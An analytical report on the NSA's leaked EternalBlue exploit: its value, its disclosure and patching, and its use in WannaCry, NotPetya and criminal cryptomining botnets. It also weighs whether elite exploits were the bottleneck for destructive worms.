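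Brokers' prices for comparable exploits are much higher, at $1 million to $7 million, and Halstead and Righetti give an upper figure of $9 million elsewhere in the same study. They think EternalBlue would be worth millions at today's prices, plausibly about $10 million. Even broker prices may understate the value of exploits. A buyer can't test an exploit thoroughly without receiving it, and a seller who hands it over for testing has nothing left to sell. Buyers who fear getting an exploit that doesn't work will pay less, and people with good exploits may then choose not to sell.

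Like the prices, the results of a contest suggest that few people can make such exploits. In 2016 Google's security researchers offered a first prize of $200,000 to anyone who could take over several Android phones knowing only the owner's phone number and email address. The contest ran for six months and drew no viable entries. But brokers offered much more than the prize, so some hackers may have preferred to sell elsewhere or not to try.

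On Halstead and Righetti's scale, a well-known criminal group can spend up to $1 million on an operation, which would have covered the cost of EternalBlue. Yet the known developers of elite exploits they found since 2020 were states, commercial surveillance vendors and one prize-winning researcher, with no criminal groups among them. Skill therefore seems to have been scarcer than money. Anyone who downloaded EternalBlue got it for free and didn't need the skill to develop it.

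### The warning and the patch

The NSA kept the flaw secret for more than five years. Accounts differ on how much this troubled the agency. Former employees told the *New York Times* that it never seriously considered telling Microsoft. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA worried a good deal about other people using the exploit, an account Schneier discussed in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. Both accounts can be true, since the agency may have worried about the risk and still accepted it.

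The theft changed the decision. Microsoft cancelled its regular monthly updates in February 2017 and issued a patch for the file-sharing flaws, MS17-010, on 14 March. Microsoft wrote in *MS17-010* (2017) that an attacker could run code remotely by sending crafted messages to an SMBv1 server. The company normally credits whoever reports a flaw, but it named nobody for these.

After the leak, this omission led to speculation. One security researcher wondered whether Microsoft had quietly bought the exploits. The head of the broker Zerodium suggested that the Shadow Brokers had supplied the information themselves. In May the *Washington Post* reported that NSA officials had learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, according to Goodin's summary in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*.

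The date of the warning is less certain. The *New York Times* put it one month before the group began publishing tools in 2017. If that refers to the April release, the warning came in mid-March, which would have left Microsoft almost no time to write and test a patch. Weaver thought the NSA had warned Microsoft in January, after the group published its list of file names. Microsoft's cancellation of its February updates fits that date better.

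The warning gave Windows users a month to install the patch before the leak. But Goodin noted that NSA officials did not tell the public how serious the flaw was. Administrators who read Microsoft's bulletin could see that the flaw was severe, but not that an unknown group had a working exploit for it. Skilled attackers could also use the patch to locate the flaw, and Russo considered the flaw effectively public from 14 March.

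Whether the NSA should have warned Microsoft sooner is harder to judge. Seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first post and the patch. Weaver accepted that the NSA could keep flaws secret while nobody else knew about them, but thought it had a duty to report them once it learned that an adversary did. On the day of the April release, he argued that the agency either could not tell what it had lost or knew and had stayed silent. The March patch resolved this complaint for the main Windows exploits, but does not explain the delay from August to January. Nobody outside the government knows when the NSA worked out that EternalBlue was among the stolen files.

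### The dispute over keeping exploits secret

WannaCry led to what Fortune called a new wave of criticism of the NSA, much of it from Microsoft. In *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He said it was not an isolated accident, because WikiLeaks had recently published information about flaws the CIA had stored. Smith wanted a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. He also accepted that Microsoft bore the first responsibility for its products, and said customers had to install updates.

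Michael Rogers, who led the NSA at the time of the leak, rejected the blame in a 2019 interview. He asked whether Toyota would be responsible if someone fixed a bomb to one of its pickup trucks and drove it into a crowd. Tom Burt, a Microsoft vice president, replied that an exploit was nothing like a truck because "it's already a bomb."

Rogers was right that other people had added the destructive payloads. But unlike a truck, EternalBlue was made only to break into computers without permission, and the worms' creators used it for that. The comparison also leaves out the NSA's choice to keep the flaw secret for five years, which left American computers exposed along with everyone else's.

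The main argument for keeping the flaw secret is its value to the NSA. According to the *New York Times*, the agency used EternalBlue in countless intelligence and counterterrorism operations. Reporting the flaw would have ended them as people installed the patch. Russo thought Smith's proposal left little room for the needs of intelligence work. Other countries also might not follow suit. When France launched an agreement against malicious cyber activity in 2018, 50 countries joined, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States did not.

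The NSA also says that it reports most of the flaws it finds, and Rogers put the share at 91 per cent. This figure counts every flaw equally, so it is a poor measure of the risk. An agency could report nine minor flaws for every one as serious as EternalBlue that it kept, and still claim to report 90 per cent.

Much of the argument depends on whether other people would have found the flaw anyway. NSA officials used the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for vulnerabilities that only their agency had the skill to exploit. Ablon and Bogart at RAND found a 5.7 per cent chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year, which comes to about 25 per cent over five years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris gave a higher estimate of 15 to 20 per cent a year, which would come to between 56 and 67 per cent over five years if the rate held. It might not hold, because people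 tend to find the easy flaws early, and those that remain are harder to find.

Even the correct rediscovery rate would have been a poor guide in this case, because it leaves out both routes by which the NSA is known to have lost its Windows exploits. Buckeye probably got its exploit by recording an NSA attack, and the Shadow Brokers got theirs by theft or from an insider, so neither had to find the flaw independently. The chance that a target records an exploit also grows each time an agency uses it.

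The US government decides which software flaws to keep secret through a multi-agency review called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a charter for the process, which favours telling the maker about a flaw unless there is an overriding reason not to. Reviewers weigh a flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to learn of the flaw. Each year, they must reconsider any flaw they have decided to keep secret.

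The charter falls well short of what Smith wanted, because agencies can still keep flaws secret. It also allows exceptions where the government has promised a foreign partner or private company not to disclose a flaw, which could cover exploits that agencies buy. The NSA has since handled at least one serious Windows flaw differently from EternalBlue, by reporting it to Microsoft so the company could patch it.

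## WannaCry and NotPetya, May and June 2017

WannaCry began on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw. NotPetya began on 27 June, 74 days after the leak and 105 days after the patch. The US government attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russia. WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers across the internet. NotPetya entered companies through a Ukrainian accounting program and used the NSA's exploits only to spread inside their networks.

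Both worms used a flaw that most Windows users could already have fixed. In Fortune's *Why the Latest Global Cyber Attack Is So Worrisome* (2017), Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode blamed organisations that had taken more than eight weeks to install the patch, which he said was plenty of time for a criminal group to build a sophisticated attack. *WannaCry ransomware attack* attributes some of the delays to systems that had to run around the clock, fears that the update would break older programs, and a shortage of staff. Other organisations had no patch to install because they ran unsupported versions of Windows, such as XP.

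### WannaCry before and after the leak

WannaCry was ordinary ransomware before it became a worm. Security researchers found an early version on 9 February 2017, and the attackers used another in March and April. According to a criminal complaint that the U.S. Department of Justice made public in 2018, these versions could spread only within a network that the attackers had already broken into and stolen passwords from. They affected few victims.

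The May version encrypted files in almost the same way as the earlier one. The main change was EternalBlue, which let WannaCry enter any unpatched computer that accepted file-sharing messages from the internet. Because little else changed, WannaCry shows unusually clearly what the exploit added. The ransomware went from a few victims to hundreds of thousands of computers within a month of the leak.

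The attackers worked from more than the Shadow Brokers' files. An analyst at the security company RiskSense published research on EternalBlue on 18 and 21 April. On 9 May the company released its own reconstruction of the exploit for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to look for weaknesses in their systems. The attackers launched WannaCry three days later. BAE Systems, a British defence company that also studies malware, found that they had probably copied at least part of RiskSense's code.

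### How WannaCry spread and why it stopped

Each infection went through four stages:

1. An infected computer searched for others, both on its own local network and at random addresses on the internet.
2. When it found one without the patch, it broke in with EternalBlue.
3. It installed DoublePulsar, the NSA backdoor.
4. It used the backdoor to install the ransomware, which encrypted the victim's files and demanded $300 to $600. The new victim's computer then began searching too.

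WannaCry spread without anyone choosing its victims. According to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*, the worm infected tens of thousands of computers an hour. By the end of the first day, the antivirus company Avast had seen more than 57,000 infections in 99 countries, with Russia, Ukraine and Taiwan hit hardest.

WannaCry could not automatically match a payment to the victim who had made it, so paying alone did not unlock the files. The few people who recovered their data had to contact the attackers and prove they had paid. By early August about 330 victims had paid a total of just over $140,000, according to the complaint, while Halstead and Righetti cite $250,000. North Korea has made far more from attacks on chosen targets, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank.

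The WannaCry attack began at 07:44 UTC, and Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher known online as MalwareTech, halted it at 15:03 by registering a web address he had noticed in its code. The address worked as a kill switch, because a copy of WannaCry that got an answer from it did not encrypt its computer. Hutchins often registered such addresses to track malware, and he had assumed that infected computers would contact this one for instructions.

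Accounts differ on how completely the kill switch stopped the spread. *WannaCry ransomware attack* says infected computers stopped passing the worm on, but Kaspersky found that the worm was still infecting machines that evening without encrypting their data. Halstead and Righetti write only that the spread slowed significantly. Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, put the number of ransoms averted in the first two weeks at 16 million in *WannaCry* (2017).

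### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya first spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80 per cent of Ukrainian companies. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) describes a backdoor that the attackers hid in one of the program's modules. ESET thought it unlikely that they could have done this without access to M.E.Doc's source code. NotPetya was a supply-chain attack, meaning one that reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

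An infection then went through these stages:

1. M.E.Doc delivered the worm to a first computer inside the victim's network. This step needed none of the NSA's exploits.
2. The worm collected passwords from that computer's memory.
3. It used the passwords to log in to other computers on the network and run itself there. It could also break into unpatched ones with EternalBlue or EternalRomance, another leaked NSA exploit, which attacks the same file-sharing service on older versions of Windows.
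4. It encrypted the victim's files, along with the parts of the disk that a computer needs to start up and find its data.

Microsoft's patch was not enough to stop NotPetya, because the malware also spread with stolen passwords. Suppose an administrator logs in to a colleague's computer to fix a problem, and her password stays in its memory. If NotPetya infects that computer, it can take the password and log in to every other machine she controls. Those machines accept the correct password whether or not they have the patch.

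NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of some international companies, such as the shipping firm Maersk, that ran M.E.Doc on computers in Ukraine. It also hit many companies in Russia. Unlike WannaCry, it did not scan the internet for victims.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their data by paying. Most researchers therefore call it a wiper, malware meant to destroy data, and regard the demand as a disguise. F-Secure's *NotPetya is Full of Bugs and Questions* gives a dissenting view from the week after the attack. Sean Sullivan, an adviser at the company, called NotPetya almost fully functional ransomware. F-Secure's laboratory found that file decryption would have worked with the right key from the author, though in practice no victim could get it.

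F-Secure's researchers also thought NotPetya's developers had rushed. For example, an infected machine could infect itself again and encrypt its files twice. F-Secure's Andy Patel suggested that WannaCry might have forced an early release by prompting people to install the patch. Microsoft's *Advanced Threat Analytics security research network technical analysis* (2017), however, calls the way NotPetya spread "sophisticated and well tested". These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft was studying how the worm moved through networks, while the double encryption was a fault in the payload. Attackers who wanted to cause damage and never planned to return the files would have had little reason to perfect the payload.

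### Which parts came from the leak

| Origin | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked from the NSA | EternalBlue and DoublePulsar | EternalBlue, EternalRomance and DoublePulsar, partly modified |
| Public or taken from other people | RiskSense's reconstruction of EternalBlue | A tool for collecting passwords, two standard tools for running programs on other computers, and part of the ransomware Petya |
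| Made by the attackers | The ransomware and the code that searched for new victims | The M.E.Doc backdoor and the code that combined the other parts |

According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, the password tool was a modified version of Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Kaspersky described the tool as a custom one resembling Mimikatz. Administrators use the two standard tools, PsExec and Windows Management Instrumentation, every day. Talos (2017), the security research group at Cisco, found that the attackers had also modified DoublePulsar. For the payload, they altered a finished copy of Petya, an existing criminal ransomware program, apparently without access to its source code.

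WannaCry's developers had worked on it for at least three months. Halstead and Righetti assume a team of one to five people, which gives a total of 3 to 25 person-months. The NSA's team spent almost a year on EternalBlue, but nobody has published the size of either team. The comparison therefore only weakly supports Halstead and Righetti's view that the exploit was by far the hardest part.

The history of worms also suggests that a shortage of good exploits had been holding attackers back. In one dataset, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worm attacks since 2009, and both came within eleven weeks of the leak. Two attacks are a small sample, though, and NotPetya could have spread using passwords alone once it had entered a network through M.E.Doc. Early versions of WannaCry also spread using passwords, but the attackers had to break into each network separately.

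F-Secure concluded that the leaked exploits were far less important to NotPetya than to WannaCry, but it did not estimate how many machines NotPetya infected through the exploits and how many through stolen passwords. By late June many organisations had installed the patch, some because of WannaCry, so NotPetya would have relied more on passwords to spread.

### The evidence against North Korea

In September 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean citizen (*North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*). The department blamed the same hacking team for the attack on Sony Pictures and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2021, the United States indicted three North Koreans over WannaCry and other attacks.

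Nathan Shields, the FBI agent who wrote the complaint, argued that one group had made every version of WannaCry. He found no sign that the source code of the early versions had ever been public, and an outsider would have struggled to make the later changes without it. The ransom notes from the spring and from May listed the same author name, "Messi". Someone edited the earlier note for 156 minutes and the later one for four, which suggests that the author reused the earlier note. The attackers also moved the ransom money from both versions through some of the same exchanges, using the same uncommon test release of the Tor browser.

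Shields then linked this group to North Korea. The February version contained the same table of data as malware used in the Sony attack and several bank break-ins. Symantec found that version on a victim's network alongside other tools of the Lazarus Group, researchers' name for the hackers behind those attacks. In 2016 a North Korean internet address had connected to a computer that the attackers later used to control the spring version. Someone at another North Korean address read the RiskSense analyst's blog on five days from 23 April to 12 May, the day of the attack.

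Schneier (2017), in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, was sceptical when he learned of the NSA's assessment and wanted to see its evidence in more detail. Vesselin Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, replied in a comment that the code pointed to the Lazarus Group, but he thought the operation was too sloppy for a state and noted that the Korean ransom note was badly written. He suspected that WannaCry was a private project that had escaped before it was ready. Hutchins has also suggested that the worm got out early, because of the errors in its code.

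The complaint supplied much of the detail that Schneier had asked for. It does not rule out Bontchev's theory that state hackers were working for themselves. But if the state had ordered the work, an early escape of the malware would also explain the errors.

emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018) raises a different objection. The Shadow Brokers had offered their Windows tools for sale in January 2017, a fact missing from the FBI's chronology. The blog's author found it suspicious that someone at a North Korean address was visiting Microsoft's technical website from 23 March, before EternalBlue was public, and thought that the January offer made other culprits far more likely.

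The January offer means that someone could have had the exploit before April, but the visits to Microsoft's site are poor evidence of this. The FBI did not know which pages the visitor had read, and the patch was already public. The spring version of WannaCry still relied on stolen passwords, and the May version probably included code that RiskSense had released three days earlier. Both facts suggest that WannaCry's developers got the exploit from public sources. The objection also does not explain the code that WannaCry shared with the Sony malware, which is stronger evidence than the site visits.

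### The evidence against Russia

ESET attributed NotPetya to TeleBots, a group that had attacked Ukraine several times before. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Dissect Stealthy Backdoor Used by NotPetya Operators* identifies TeleBots as the group that researchers had earlier called BlackEnergy and Sandworm. ESET had found similar supply-chain attacks by TeleBots against Ukraine.

The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Sophos News (2018) complained that they had offered no technical evidence, only the observation that the attack seemed aimed at Ukraine. It said this made the accusation easy for Russia to dismiss. In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for NotPetya and other attacks.

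F-Secure recorded a burst of file-sharing traffic from Russia around the time of the NotPetya attack, 95 per cent of it from a single address in Moscow, but considered this evidence inconclusive. NotPetya did not search the internet for victims, so the traffic is unlikely to have come from the worm.

The damage to Russian companies is weak evidence against attributing the attack to Russia. The attackers chose an entry point that limited the worm mainly to businesses with Ukrainian operations, and some of those businesses were Russian. Halstead and Righetti treat the harm to Russia as unforeseen.

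### Whether NotPetya's authors had the exploits early

Halstead and Righetti note in their timeline that NotPetya's developers may have had the NSA's exploits in February 2017, two months before the leak. If so, Russia did not get the exploits from the leak, though the leak may have made them easier to use without attracting suspicion. Once anyone could download EternalBlue, its use in an attack no longer pointed to the few people who might have had it before.

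The February date comes from F-Secure's analysis. The software that turns source code into a finished program usually records the date, and some of the small programs NotPetya used to spread were dated February. Infosecurity Magazine's *NotPetya Development May Have Started Before EternalBlue* reports the theory and includes a footnote in which Patel clarified that the February dates had no bearing on when the developers added the NSA exploits. That code was in the worm's main file, which was dated June, so F-Secure could not tell when they had added it.

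The malware's developers were therefore probably building tools for spreading it in February, but the dates don't establish whether they had EternalBlue by then. Halstead and Righetti also cite research that Sandworm began work on NotPetya in December 2016. If that is right, Russia planned the attack before the leak and may have added the exploits later.

Schneier wrote in *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* that most people believed Russia was behind the Shadow Brokers. If it was, Russia could also have had the exploits that way. NotPetya adds no evidence that Russia was behind the group, since anyone could have had the same exploits by June.

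### What the leak gave each state

Premise 3, that the leak let people do damage they could not otherwise have done, holds on only one of Halstead and Righetti's two readings of 2017. If a state had no elite exploits of its own, the leak gave it a new ability, so the premise holds. If the state had some but was saving them for espionage, the premise is false as worded, though the leak may still have caused the damage by making the state willing to do what it already could.

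North Korea is a better example of a state gaining a new ability. Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which it has used an elite zero-day, although it has used lesser ones. They estimate a 33 per cent chance that a state in its class could develop an elite exploit within a year. The median expert in their survey put the chance at 27 per cent and the median forecaster at 70 per cent. Only four experts answered this part, and individual answers ranged from a few per cent to more than half.

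These estimates partly depend on WannaCry itself. Halstead and Righetti doubt North Korea's ability partly because WannaCry used a leaked exploit, so it would be circular to use their doubt to explain WannaCry. The attackers' use of RiskSense's code does not prove that they lacked this ability either. Stolen exploits are cheaper than new ones, as Baram noted, so even a capable state may take one, as Sofacy did in 2015.

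The history of WannaCry has the same limitation. The exploit greatly extended the worm's reach, but that does not establish that North Korea had nothing comparable, because a state hoarding a better exploit would not have used it in the February ransomware either. The errors in the code and the lack of any known elite zero-day make it more likely that North Korea had no such exploit. The worm may also have escaped by accident, in which case nobody decided to use up an exploit.

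Russia fits the other reading. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a state in Russia's class could develop an elite exploit at 94 or 95 per cent, as did the median expert and the median forecaster. NotPetya's developers also had the skill to compromise M.E.Doc and to combine several ways of spreading. By June 2017, Russia would have lost almost nothing by using EternalBlue in a noisy attack.

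Even under this reading, exploits were scarce. Halstead and Righetti point out that a state with plenty of them would not have needed to save its own. But Russia could have attacked Ukrainian companies through M.E.Doc using stolen passwords and no NSA exploits, and patched machines would have been just as exposed as unpatched ones. Premise 3 is therefore well supported for WannaCry, but the leak explains only the part of NotPetya's damage that depended on unpatched machines.

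## What criminals did with the leaked tools, 2017 onwards

Criminals were making money from the NSA's exploits before WannaCry began. They used EternalBlue mainly to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers and to move through networks they had already entered. No criminal group is known to have used it in a worm as destructive as WannaCry or NotPetya.

### Adylkuzz

Mining a cryptocurrency means running the calculations that confirm its transactions, in return for new coins. Mining is legal but uses a lot of electricity and computing time, so some criminals do it on machines they have broken into. By 2017 Bitcoin mining generally required specialised equipment, but ordinary computers could still mine Monero, which is also harder to trace.

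Just after the WannaCry attack, researchers at the security company Proofpoint connected an unpatched computer to the internet, expecting the worm to infect it. Instead, within 20 minutes a program called Adylkuzz was using the computer to mine Monero for the attackers, and the same thing happened each time they repeated the test. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* dates the campaign to 2 May 2017 at the latest. Payments to one of the attackers' Monero addresses rose from 24 April, ten days after the leak and 18 days before WannaCry, so the campaign may have begun then, but Proofpoint was not sure that its sample from that day had spread through EternalBlue.

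Like WannaCry, the cryptocurrency miner Adylkuzz existed before attackers began spreading it with leaked tools. Proofpoint had a version from October 2014. In 2017 the operators used more than 20 servers to scan the internet for vulnerable machines, break in with EternalBlue and install the miner through DoublePulsar. Adylkuzz could not find new victims by itself, according to SonicWall's *Attackers use EternalBlue exploit to enroll Adylkuzz mining botnet*, so it was not a worm.

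Once installed, Adylkuzz blocked file-sharing messages to stop other malware from entering the same way. Proofpoint thought this might have slowed WannaCry, because the worm could not enter a machine that Adylkuzz was already using for mining.

Proofpoint's early figures suggested that Adylkuzz might be larger than WannaCry, but Avast's *Meet Adylkuzz* reports that the company had blocked about 92,000 Adylkuzz attacks on its customers and more than 250,000 WannaCry attacks. However, blocked attacks are an imperfect measure of infections because a worm may attack the same computer many times.

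SecurityWeek reported that three Monero addresses used by Adylkuzz's operators received about $43,000 in total. Proofpoint expected to find many more, because the operators seemed to switch addresses regularly to avoid drawing attention to any one of them. They had been active for at least ten days before WannaCry led researchers to look for EternalBlue. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued an alert, *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign*, on 18 May 2017.

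### Smominru and WannaMine

A botnet is a group of infected computers under common control. *MyKings*, a study by Szappanos for the security company Sophos, found that the botnet Smominru, also known as MyKings, was already active in 2016, before the leak. Its operators later added EternalBlue. One of their early packages, which they named "nsa.zip", consisted of the Shadow Brokers' files with a few additions (Sophos, 2019).

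Proofpoint's *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators* describes the botnet in early 2018. Proofpoint and two partners redirected some of its traffic to their own server and counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines. Most appeared to be servers, and the largest numbers were in Russia, India and Taiwan. The operators had mined about 8,900 Monero, then worth $2.8 million to $3.6 million, and were mining about $8,500 worth a day.

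Proofpoint asked the operators' mining service to ban their address, and it did. The operators registered new web domains and resumed mining under another address, but they seem to have lost about a third of the botnet.

Later counts were smaller. Red Sky Alliance's *Smominru Botnet* reports victims who connected to the botnet over six days. Harpaz (2019), in *The Massive Propagation Of The Smominru Botnet*, used records from one of the attackers' servers, which her team at the security company Guardicore had accessed.

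| Date | Count | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | More than 526,000 | Infected machines that Proofpoint and its partners identified by sinkholing |
| March 2019 | About 316,000 | Victims that Red Sky Alliance saw connect over six days |
| August 2019 | 90,000 | Machines infected during the month, from the records Harpaz studied |
| December 2019 | About 43,900 | Public internet addresses of infected machines that Sophos observed |

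The table does not show that the botnet shrank by nine-tenths, because each team counted something different. Many machines in one office can also share a single public address, so counting addresses can miss some of them.

Smominru also guessed weak passwords for databases, remote logins and the servers that store security-camera footage, so these infections cannot all be attributed to the NSA's exploit. Szappanos found that Smominru used EternalBlue to spread further inside networks, although Proofpoint had seen at least 25 servers using the exploit to infect new machines. The leak gave an existing criminal business another way to grow, but the published figures do not show how many infections came from the exploit.

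By December 2019 mining brought in only about $300 a day, mainly because the price of Monero had fallen. The operators also had a program that detected when a victim copied a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with one of theirs, so that the victim sent them money by mistake. In 2021 researchers at Avast found that at least $24 million had gone into wallets tied to the botnet since 2019, though they could not attribute all of it to the botnet, according to Gen Digital, Avast's parent company. The Record, a security news site, reported that most of the money appeared to come from swapped addresses rather than mining.

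WannaMine, another Monero miner, spread by itself. Researchers at Panda Security discovered it at the end of October 2017, according to *WannaMine* (Tkachenko, 2018). It collected passwords with Mimikatz and tried them on other machines on the network, then used EternalBlue if they failed. CrowdStrike judged in *WannaMine Cryptomining* (2018) that the attack had not required much sophistication, because its makers had learned from the work of more innovative states and criminals.

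Cryptocurrency mining could still do serious damage. One CrowdStrike client found nearly all its computers unusable because the miner had taken up their processing power. CrowdStrike had also seen mining stop some businesses from operating for days or weeks.

### Banking malware and ransomware

Other criminals used EternalBlue only after they had entered a network some different way. One example was Retefe, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, which mostly targeted customers in Austria, Sweden, Switzerland and Japan. It arrived in an email with a Word document attached. If the recipient opened a shortcut in the document and accepted a warning, Retefe redirected their banking traffic through computers that the thieves controlled.

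Proofpoint's *Retefe banking Trojan leverages EternalBlue exploit in Swiss campaigns* reports that from 5 September 2017 Retefe also used EternalBlue to infect other machines on the victim's network. Its developers had taken most of the exploit code from a public demonstration on GitHub. The copies installed this way lacked the exploit, so they could not spread further. By 20 September the developers had removed the exploit, but Proofpoint did not say why.

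TrickBot, a more widespread banking program, added EternalBlue too. Trend Micro's *Retefe Banking Malware Starts Leveraging EternalBlue* says that TrickBot and a third program, Emotet, were inspired by the WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks. Ransomware gangs, including the one behind Ryuk, later commonly used TrickBot to get into victims' systems.

However, ransomware gangs did not necessarily need EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti write that attackers often try to become administrators of a victim's whole network, which lets them send ransomware to every machine at once. Stolen passwords can be enough to gain that access, even when the machines are patched.

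### The dispute over Baltimore

On 7 May 2019 ransomware disabled many of the Baltimore city government's computers. Later that month the *New York Times* reported that EternalBlue had played a key part in the attack, in the same investigation that described the exploit's development. The Soufan Center repeated the claim on 29 May and said that attackers had also used EternalBlue against Allentown, Pennsylvania, and San Antonio, Texas.

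The claim about Baltimore was soon disputed. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said NSA leaders had told him there was no evidence that EternalBlue had been involved. Krebs on Security reported in June that the malware analyst Joe Stewart had examined a sample of RobbinHood, the ransomware used in the attack, and found no trace of the exploit.

The NSA had an obvious interest in denying a connection, but Stewart's analysis did not rely on the agency's statements. The analysis is good evidence that RobbinHood did not use EternalBlue to spread, though it does not show whether the intruders ran the exploit separately to move through the network before installing the ransomware. Outsiders could not check the *Times* account because it relied on unnamed experts briefed on the case.

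Even if the *Times* was right, the Baltimore attack would be little evidence of the danger of secret exploits, because Microsoft had issued the patch almost 26 months earlier.

### Why quiet attacks paid better

WannaCry infected 230,000 to 300,000 computers and earned $140,000 to $250,000, or about 50 cents to $1.10 per machine. Smominru had earned $5 to $7 for each machine in the botnet by early 2018. The comparison is rough, because machines joined and left the botnet over many months. Cryptocurrency prices had also surged in late 2017, as Sophos noted, which raised the value of what the operators had already mined.

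Part of the difference came from WannaCry's poor payment system. But a miner also has an advantage over any ransomware, because it makes money from every infected machine without the owner's cooperation. Smominru made $8,500 a day, which was less than two cents per machine. Few owners would notice such a small theft, and the income continued as long as they didn't notice.

The operators therefore had a reason to keep machines running and to keep competitors out. Smominru deleted rival malware, removed accounts that other gangs had created and closed the connections those gangs might use to return. An attacker who encrypts a computer's files, by contrast, gets one chance to be paid and alerts the owner to the break-in.

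Ransomware can earn far more per victim if the attacker chooses victims who can pay. Negotiating a ransom takes time, so a gang earns more from a few large companies than from thousands of households. North Korea also made more by attacking one large target. According to Halstead and Righetti, it stole up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025, thousands of times what it made from WannaCry.

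A global worm also attracts police attention. Governments press each other to arrest people who cause widespread damage, and a gang in a tolerant country may lose its protection if its worm infects computers there. Halstead and Righetti give the example of DarkSide, whose ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline in the United States caused a diplomatic incident. Russia, which rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, arrested members of the group. Another gang, BlackMatter, avoided certain sectors for this reason.

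### How many machines stayed unpatched

These attacks depended on people not installing Microsoft's update. About 400 million systems were vulnerable before the patch. Microsoft released an emergency patch for versions of Windows it no longer supported, including Windows XP, on the weekend of the WannaCry attack.

In May 2019, two years after WannaCry, TechCrunch reported that up to 1.7 million machines were still vulnerable, based on data from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. This is less than half a per cent of the original total, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Shodan covers only machines reachable from the internet, while the original total included those inside private networks.

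Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 made up 85 per cent of the Smominru infections recorded that August. Microsoft was still issuing security updates for both, as Computerworld's *Secrets of latest Smominru botnet variant revealed in new attack* pointed out. The victims included universities, medical firms and even security companies. Harpaz found that a quarter of them had been infected more than once, apparently because they had removed the malware without fixing the weakness that let it in.

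In January 2026, nearly nine years after the patch, *WannaMine Cryptominer Analysis* (Mikhalov, 2026) still listed EternalBlue as one of the two ways WannaMine reaches its victims, the other being email. This indicates that some vulnerable machines remain, but not how many.

### Whether the exploit was the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that elite exploits are the main obstacle to destructive worms. Their historical evidence comes from the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's dataset of 17 major worms between 1998 and 2023. Thirteen appeared between 1999 and 2004, and two more in 2007 and 2008. The dataset lists no others until WannaCry and NotPetya.

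The early worms had easier ways to spread. Most travelled by email, and of the 15 before 2009 only Nimda, Sasser and Conficker used what Halstead and Righetti count as elite exploits. Email companies then began filtering out malicious messages. In 2004 Microsoft made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current software from 5 to 90 per cent. After these changes, a worm's author needed a much better exploit, and nobody released one publicly until 2017.

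But malware had also become harder to write. A study by Calleja and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that the average piece of malware took about one person-month of work in 2000 and ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU, an email worm that infected about 50 million systems in 2000, took about two person-weeks. A rise in the work required would have reduced the number of worms even if good exploits had been free.

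The dataset also leaves out some relevant worms, because it includes only those that hit a significant number of companies and caused damage that a public source put above $800 million. (The next section discusses how unreliable such figures are.) For example, WannaMine spread by itself using EternalBlue but does not appear. The list is therefore better evidence about worms that caused a public disaster than about how many people could build a worm.

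Another omission is EternalRocks, a worm that combined seven of the NSA's tools. Some observers thought it more complex than WannaCry, which used two. Halstead and Righetti take it as weak evidence that getting the exploits had been the main obstacle, since someone built an elaborate worm within weeks of obtaining them.

EternalRocks also complicates the view that most or all of the non-state actors who wanted to release a worm like WannaCry were unable to. Its author had a working worm and could have bought a destructive payload cheaply, but did not add one. Nobody has established who wrote it or how many people took part. If the author was a lone hacker, at least one such person had most of the skill needed and did not want the damage. If a state was responsible, the case is not evidence about criminals.

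Other evidence suggests that the remaining work was hard. Only states turned the leaked code into destructive worms on a global scale, and even North Korea's programmers made serious mistakes. WannaCry also took an estimated 3 to 25 person-months of work, which is a long time because the exploit becomes less useful as people install the patch.

The timing of the criminals' attacks fits this. The Adylkuzz gang was operating within weeks of the leak, but it used servers to scan for victims, so it did not have to write a worm. WannaMine, which did spread by itself, was not discovered until six months after the leak, when many organisations had already installed the patch.

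### Lack of skill and lack of motive

The absence of a criminal WannaCry could mean that criminals were unable to build one or that they did not want to. Conficker, a worm from 2008, is the clearest case of criminals not wanting to cause such an attack. A Ukrainian cybercrime group built it with an elite exploit, and it infected about 10 million systems, far more than WannaCry. The group intended to make money from the resulting botnet, but the worm spread further than planned and drew the attention of security experts around the world. The botnet became "too hot to use", and the group never launched a significant attack with it.

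Conficker's makers had the exploit, a working worm and millions of infected machines. They lacked a way to profit without being caught. Halstead and Righetti think some other criminal groups were also very likely able to release destructive worms between 1998 and 2008, but they know of no group that released one expecting it to cause damage on a national scale.

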